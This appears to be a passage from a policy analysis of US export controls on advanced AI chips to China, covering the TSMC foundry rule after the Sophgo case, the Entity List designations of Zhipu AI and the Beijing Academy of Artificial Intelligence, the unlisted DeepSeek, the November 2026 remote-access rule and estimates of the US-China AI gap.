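A Chinese company cannot become either kind of trusted designer, because BIS reasoned that such companies could face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Even if BIS had never listed Sophgo, the company's own description of the chip would no longer have been enough under this rule. TSMC or an approved packaging company would have had to vouch for the finished product.

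The rule is weaker against a front company that poses as a Taiwanese designer and hides its Chinese owner, because the foundry would still be relying on the designer's word about both performance and ownership. The quarterly reports and a questionnaire about the customer are meant to catch such cases.

### A doubtful licence requirement, and the November 2026 rule

The presumption placed a chip in a restricted category, but the worldwide licence requirement for that category came from another January 2025 measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, it became unclear whether TSMC still needed a licence to send presumed AI chips to an unvetted designer in a country such as Malaysia.

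In June 2026, former State Department official Chris McGuire and Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, warned that Chinese companies could still have custom chips made through front companies or subsidiaries, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Warren argued in July that BIS had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule work. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, but Warren wrote that he had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

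Moolenaar was milder in August, calling the problem an ambiguity and writing that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. There is no public evidence of a second case on Sophgo's scale, but Warren and Moolenaar both asked BIS for information that could reveal one.

BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 rule, which took effect on the 19th, as a measure on remote access to data centres and did not mention foundries. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also narrows the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps US control over advanced AI chips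 made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent.

For the Chinese customers affected, TSMC must treat a chip as controlled and obtain a licence unless an exception applies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It can no longer conclude from a chip's technical characteristics that the chip falls outside the controls. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained licences. Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

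TSMC's new guidance also addresses the use of front companies by requiring closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through overseas subsidiaries.

### From naming companies to presuming risk

Huawei was already on the Entity List when it received these dies, but the listing helped only if TSMC knew the dies were going to Huawei. A new front company costs little to set up and has no record to check, so BIS may not identify it in time, but a presumption applies from the company's first order.

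The new controls put many harmless chips under suspicion. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old, and Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, warns that the controls threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

A Shanghai company that is not on the Entity List might design a television chip with 5 billion transistors for TSMC's 16-nanometre process. From January 2025, TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan, attest to the transistor count and deliver it without a licence. If the company loses that route under the November 2026 rule, it will have to apply for a licence, redesign the chip for an older process or find a Chinese foundry, even though it has done nothing wrong and the chip is far too weak to train a large AI model.

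This company cannot get approval because of where it is based. Small designers in Taiwan or allied countries can apply, but they must complete the paperwork and risk delays, while large companies such as Nvidia and Apple were approved from the start.

Foundries and packaging companies outside China could also lose business. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported fears that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies would suffer because BIS had sharply narrowed the route based on approved packaging companies. According to the article, BIS aimed to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

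The 2025 rule was easier to justify as a response to Sophgo, since it let honest Chinese designers show that their chips were weak. The 2026 rule removes much of that opportunity, even when TSMC has checked the chip itself. Preventing lying does not fully explain this change. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If so, the new rule also stops Chinese companies from having TSMC make AI chips that comply with the performance limits. That may serve US policy on AI, but it goes further than keeping chips from Huawei.

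### The investigation of TSMC

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more in a US investigation. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $500 million worth of wafers could lead to a $1 billion penalty.

Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential" in August 2026, and no fine, settlement or decision to close the case appears to have become public since. In explaining the foundry rule, BIS acknowledged that its earlier guidance had not fully enabled foundries to tell which chips were restricted. This gives TSMC's position some support and could help it argue for a smaller penalty, though it would help less if investigators found that TSMC had specific reasons to suspect that Sophgo's order was really for Huawei.

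## Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, January and March 2025

Zhipu AI's Entity List designation took effect on 16 January 2025, the same day as Sophgo's. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and builds large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It now uses the name Z.ai outside China.

BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ten weeks later. The Academy is a non-profit research institute founded in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and one of Zhipu's founders, led its early work on large models. BIS's entries list addresses for the two organisations in neighbouring buildings at 1 Zhongguancun East Road.

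### What each listing changed

BIS gave different reasons for the two listings. In the Federal Register (2025), it wrote that Zhipu's ten companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not allege any purchase, military customer or military product.

BIS was more specific about the Academy and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company with an address on the same floor. It said they had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items to support military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

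Applications for a licence to supply either organisation face the same presumption of denial, however its listing is worded. The wording could matter if either organisation asks to be removed from the list. The Academy could try to show that it has no defence projects, whereas Zhipu would have to show that its ordinary AI research does not help the military.

The main legal difference is that only the Academy's entries carry footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods. Zhipu may therefore still have been able to buy weaker foreign chips and other parts that the Academy lost access to. The product-based controls still applied to both, so the absence of footnote 4 gave Zhipu no way to buy the processors best suited to training large models.

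BIS did not explain why it left footnote 4 off Zhipu's entries. The footnote can stop a foreign foundry from making chips that a listed entity designed. BIS said the Academy designed chips, but Zhipu does not, which may be why its entries lack the footnote. However, BIS does not reserve the footnote for chip designers, since in 2023 it applied it to 4Paradigm, which mainly sells AI software.

Zhipu lost the right to buy ordinary American goods, software and technology without a licence, including items that unlisted Chinese developers can still buy. It kept access to published research and most openly released software, which the EAR generally do not cover. For a company that trains models on rented computers using largely open software, the licence requirement is a much smaller loss than a chip designer's loss of TSMC as a manufacturer.

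### The military claims and the denials

BIS did not name a military unit, a contract or a weapons project in either rule. The public evidence mostly concerns the organisations' ties to the Chinese state. The Academy had government backing from the start, and state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu in March 2025, after BIS listed it. Many Chinese technology companies have similar ties, and state investment alone does not show that a company works for the military.

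Zhipu said the decision "lacks a factual basis" and that the listing would not substantially affect its operations, according to *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion* (2025), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of a South China Morning Post story.

According to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, the Academy said it was shocked that the United States had listed "a private non-profit scientific research institution" and asked it to reverse the decision. The word "private" understates how much government support the institute receives, but the Academy was right that BIS had published no facts to support the charge.

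BIS may have good classified evidence that it cannot publish without exposing intelligence sources. Its claim about the Academy is specific enough for documents to confirm or refute, but its claim about Zhipu is so broad that it could apply to almost any leading Chinese AI laboratory.

### Zhipu after the listing

Zhipu continued to raise money after it was added to the Entity List. Investors had valued it at 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in September 2024, and its backers included Alibaba and Tencent, according to Report. On 8 January 2026 it went public in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, raising about HK$4.35 billion ($558 million).

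Zhipu had revenue of 312 million yuan in 2024 and lost nearly 3 billion yuan. In the first half of 2025 it spent about 1.1 billion yuan on computing services for research, which was roughly six times its revenue for the period and more than 70 percent of its research spending. The figures do not show how much of this cost was due to the Entity List designation rather than the general shortage of advanced chips in China or the expense of building larger models.

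Zhipu kept releasing models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-4.6 that September. It adapted GLM-4.6 to run on chips from Cambricon and Moore Threads. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend processors. GLM-5, a much larger model with 744 billion parameters, followed in February. Zhipu said it could run on chips from seven Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and the unlisted designers MetaX and Enflame.

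GLM-Image is better evidence than GLM-5 that Zhipu can train on Chinese chips, although it is a much smaller model. The list of chips that can run GLM-5 does not show which ones Zhipu used to train it, and running a finished model is much easier than training one. A small group of processors can hold the model and calculate its replies, but training a large model may require thousands of processors to exchange results for weeks, and slow links or frequent faults can waste much of their time.

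MiniMax, a Chinese model developer not on the Entity List, is a rough comparison for Zhipu. It went public in Hong Kong one day after Zhipu and raised about $620 million. Its shares doubled on their first day, while Zhipu's rose 13 percent. Investors may have discounted Zhipu's shares because of its Entity List designation, but the two companies also have different customers. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from users abroad, while Zhipu sold mainly to Chinese organisations.

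So far Zhipu's prediction looks broadly right. The company has raised money and released stronger models at about the same pace as rivals that are not on the Entity List. It might have grown faster had it not been added to the list, but no public data isolate that effect.

### What changed at the Academy

By law, the Academy lost licence-free access to American goods and a wide range of foreign-made ones. It has no sales or share price by which to judge the damage.

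The Academy continued its public research after the listing. In June 2025, less than three months later, it introduced Wujie, a family of models that includes some for controlling robots. It also develops FlagOS, open-source software that helps the same AI model run on chips from different makers. Work on FlagOS began before the listing, but such software became more useful to the Academy once foreign processors were harder to buy.

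The listing may have harmed the Academy in ways that its announcements would not reveal. A foreign university might avoid a joint project, or a supplier might refuse a legal sale because checking the rules would cost more than the sale is worth. There is little public evidence on whether this has happened.

### DeepSeek, approved for listing but not listed

DeepSeek's low-cost model alarmed US technology investors in January 2025. That March, BIS added 80 organisations to the Entity List, including the Academy but not DeepSeek, as Tom's Hardware noted in *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

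Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the interagency committee later approved DeepSeek for listing, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. But the Commerce Department had not published the listings by 16 June 2026. A listing does not bind suppliers until the department publishes it, so the department can in effect block a listing after losing the committee's vote.

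People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. At least 75 of the waiting companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. BIS did not answer Reuters' questions about the delay, but said it used many tools, including the list, every day.

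BIS listed Zhipu but not DeepSeek, although the public claims against DeepSeek are more detailed. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced US chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official offered no public proof, but a shell-company purchase is a specific act that investigators can check.

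Delay is harmful even though suppliers already know about large companies such as DeepSeek, because they may know nothing about a small distributor that resells restricted chips. Sources told Reuters that US officials had identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and planned to list others for supplying Russian drones recovered in Poland.

The next known additions, in November 2026, were seven companies in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek was not among them, and there appears to have been no public notice of its listing since.

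DeepSeek and Zhipu faced the same limits on advanced chips throughout this period. A listing would end DeepSeek's licence-free access to weaker American chips, software and other supplies, but it would not stop either company from renting powerful processors abroad.

### Renting chips abroad

An Entity List entry restricts the supply of items to the listed party. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia processors, installs them in Johor and rents them to Zhipu over the internet, the Malaysian company keeps possession of the processors. Zhipu can upload its data, train a model and download it. Neither the Entity List nor the product-based controls clearly prohibited this arrangement.

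BIS addressed such arrangements in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced processors will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000.

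Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-processor servers. It is equal to about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000.

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower links. The full run took about 2.8 million processor-hours, or about two months. On 758 such processors, it would take about five months if they worked equally efficiently. A Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power for experiments and smaller models, but it would struggle to keep up with competitors that use tens of thousands of newer processors.

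The limit covers linked data centres as well as single sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one large cluster between two connected buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, a Malaysian operator might install 2,000 H100s for a European customer and later rent 1,000 of them to DeepSeek. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the new use would require a licence even though the original purchase complied with the rules.

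Unconnected sites may still offer a partial way around the limit. They would be poorly suited to training one large model, but each could run its own copy of the model to answer users' questions. The rule therefore seems likely to restrict training more than everyday use, although suppliers may refuse both kinds of business to avoid the risk.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions. BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. If BIS is right, some operators may face penalties for business they had considered lawful.

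The same rule requires a licence to send advanced processors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to some US-owned customers. The remote-access test depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, so it applies equally to Zhipu and DeepSeek, whether or not BIS lists them.

### Megaspeed and an Alibaba unit

Days later, BIS used the Entity List against companies that may help others get chips. The seven entries cover Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore; related companies in Malaysia and Thailand; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. License applications for all seven face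 a presumption of denial.

According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over suspicions that it had routed Nvidia processors to China. Nvidia, its most important supplier, stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after investigators asked for its sales records. BIS listed the company about 17 months later. The rule of 19 November already required a licence to send advanced processors to any of the seven, so the listing mainly added a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence, and a licence requirement for less powerful goods.

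Singapore is conducting its own inquiry. According to ChinaTechNews, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips had passed through the country and that Singapore was seeking more information from the United States.

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied that the unit had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to use "all legal avenues" to defend itself (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). The denial does not fully rebut BIS's charge, because BIS can list a company for what it might do. BIS has not said publicly what Apex did to make diversion a significant risk.

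The rule does not name Alibaba, and while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not extend to other companies in the group. In June, the Pentagon had added Alibaba to its list of companies linked to China's military, according to The Star's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026). That list does not impose the Commerce Department's licence requirements.

### The reported delay of GLM-5.5

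Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026 but may not appear until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). The article links the delay to the limits on computing abroad but cites no source for it. It adds that Moonshot AI, an unlisted Chinese developer, may need a year or more between major models instead of about six months.

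The timing leaves the rule's effect uncertain. If Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, it had probably finished most of the training before the rule took effect on the 19th. Existing data centres also still had three months to apply for licences. The rule could have interrupted the final stages of training or left Z.ai with too few processors to serve customers, but the company may also have had ordinary technical problems.

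If the report is right, the remote-access rule slowed Zhipu more in a few weeks than being on the Entity List had in almost two years. The rule would also have affected developers on and off the list in much the same way.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch measured how long it took a Chinese model to match the combined benchmark score of an earlier US model. Such scores can miss differences in reliability, and they exclude unreleased models.

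This estimate reflects everything that affects model quality, including chips, talent, money, smuggling, rented processors and any copying from US models. Reuters reported that the US developer Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models. The estimate cannot isolate the effect of the product-based controls, let alone that of Zhipu's listing, and it does not measure the effect of the remote-access rule, which came later.

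The difference in computing power is larger. In April 2025, Epoch researchers estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 percent. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide their clusters. The estimate also counts machines by location, so a Malaysian cluster rented to a Chinese developer would not add to China's share. The gap may partly reflect the product-based controls, which limit what China can import, but American companies also spent far more on data centres.

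In December 2025, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. His forecast covers only Huawei's new production, so it leaves out imported chips, rented chips and other Chinese designers. It is most relevant to the controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and to Huawei's own listing. McGuire supports strict controls, and his forecast is sensitive to assumptions about how many usable chips SMIC can make.

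A seven-month gap in models is surprisingly small given these differences in hardware. Chinese developers can learn from published research, train more efficiently and rent processors abroad. They may also need less computing power to reproduce a result than a US company needed to achieve it first. The effects of the November 2026 rule will indicate how much of their progress depended on renting processors.

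### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls create the competitors the United States fears. A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent Nvidia processors has to spend its money on Chinese ones. Chinese designers can invest that revenue in better products, and developers that adapt their software to Chinese processors become less likely to return to Nvidia. EconoTimes similarly warns that tighter limits on access could reduce Nvidia's sales and divide the industry into separate American and Chinese systems. The US Semiconductor Industry Association warned in January 2025 that such policies could undercut American leadership.

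Some evidence supports part of this argument. Chinese chip designers' sales have grown quickly, Zhipu has adapted its models to their products, and Alibaba is counting on its own chips to soften the effect of the remote-access rule, according to ChinaTechNews.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022 and would have continued even with full access to Nvidia's. They also argue that SMIC and the memory makers cannot meet current demand, so additional orders do not immediately produce more chips. Meanwhile, US companies can use their larger supply of computing power to improve their models.

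This reply is stronger over the next few years than over the next decade. The controls give China more reason to build its own chip industry but also make it harder to do so. Which effect is larger depends largely on when Chinese companies can make advanced manufacturing equipment and enough high-bandwidth memory. Listing Zhipu did little to change that date. Listing the eleventh company in the same rule, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, may matter more, because BIS listed it for helping to develop lithography technology, which factories use to print circuits onto silicon.
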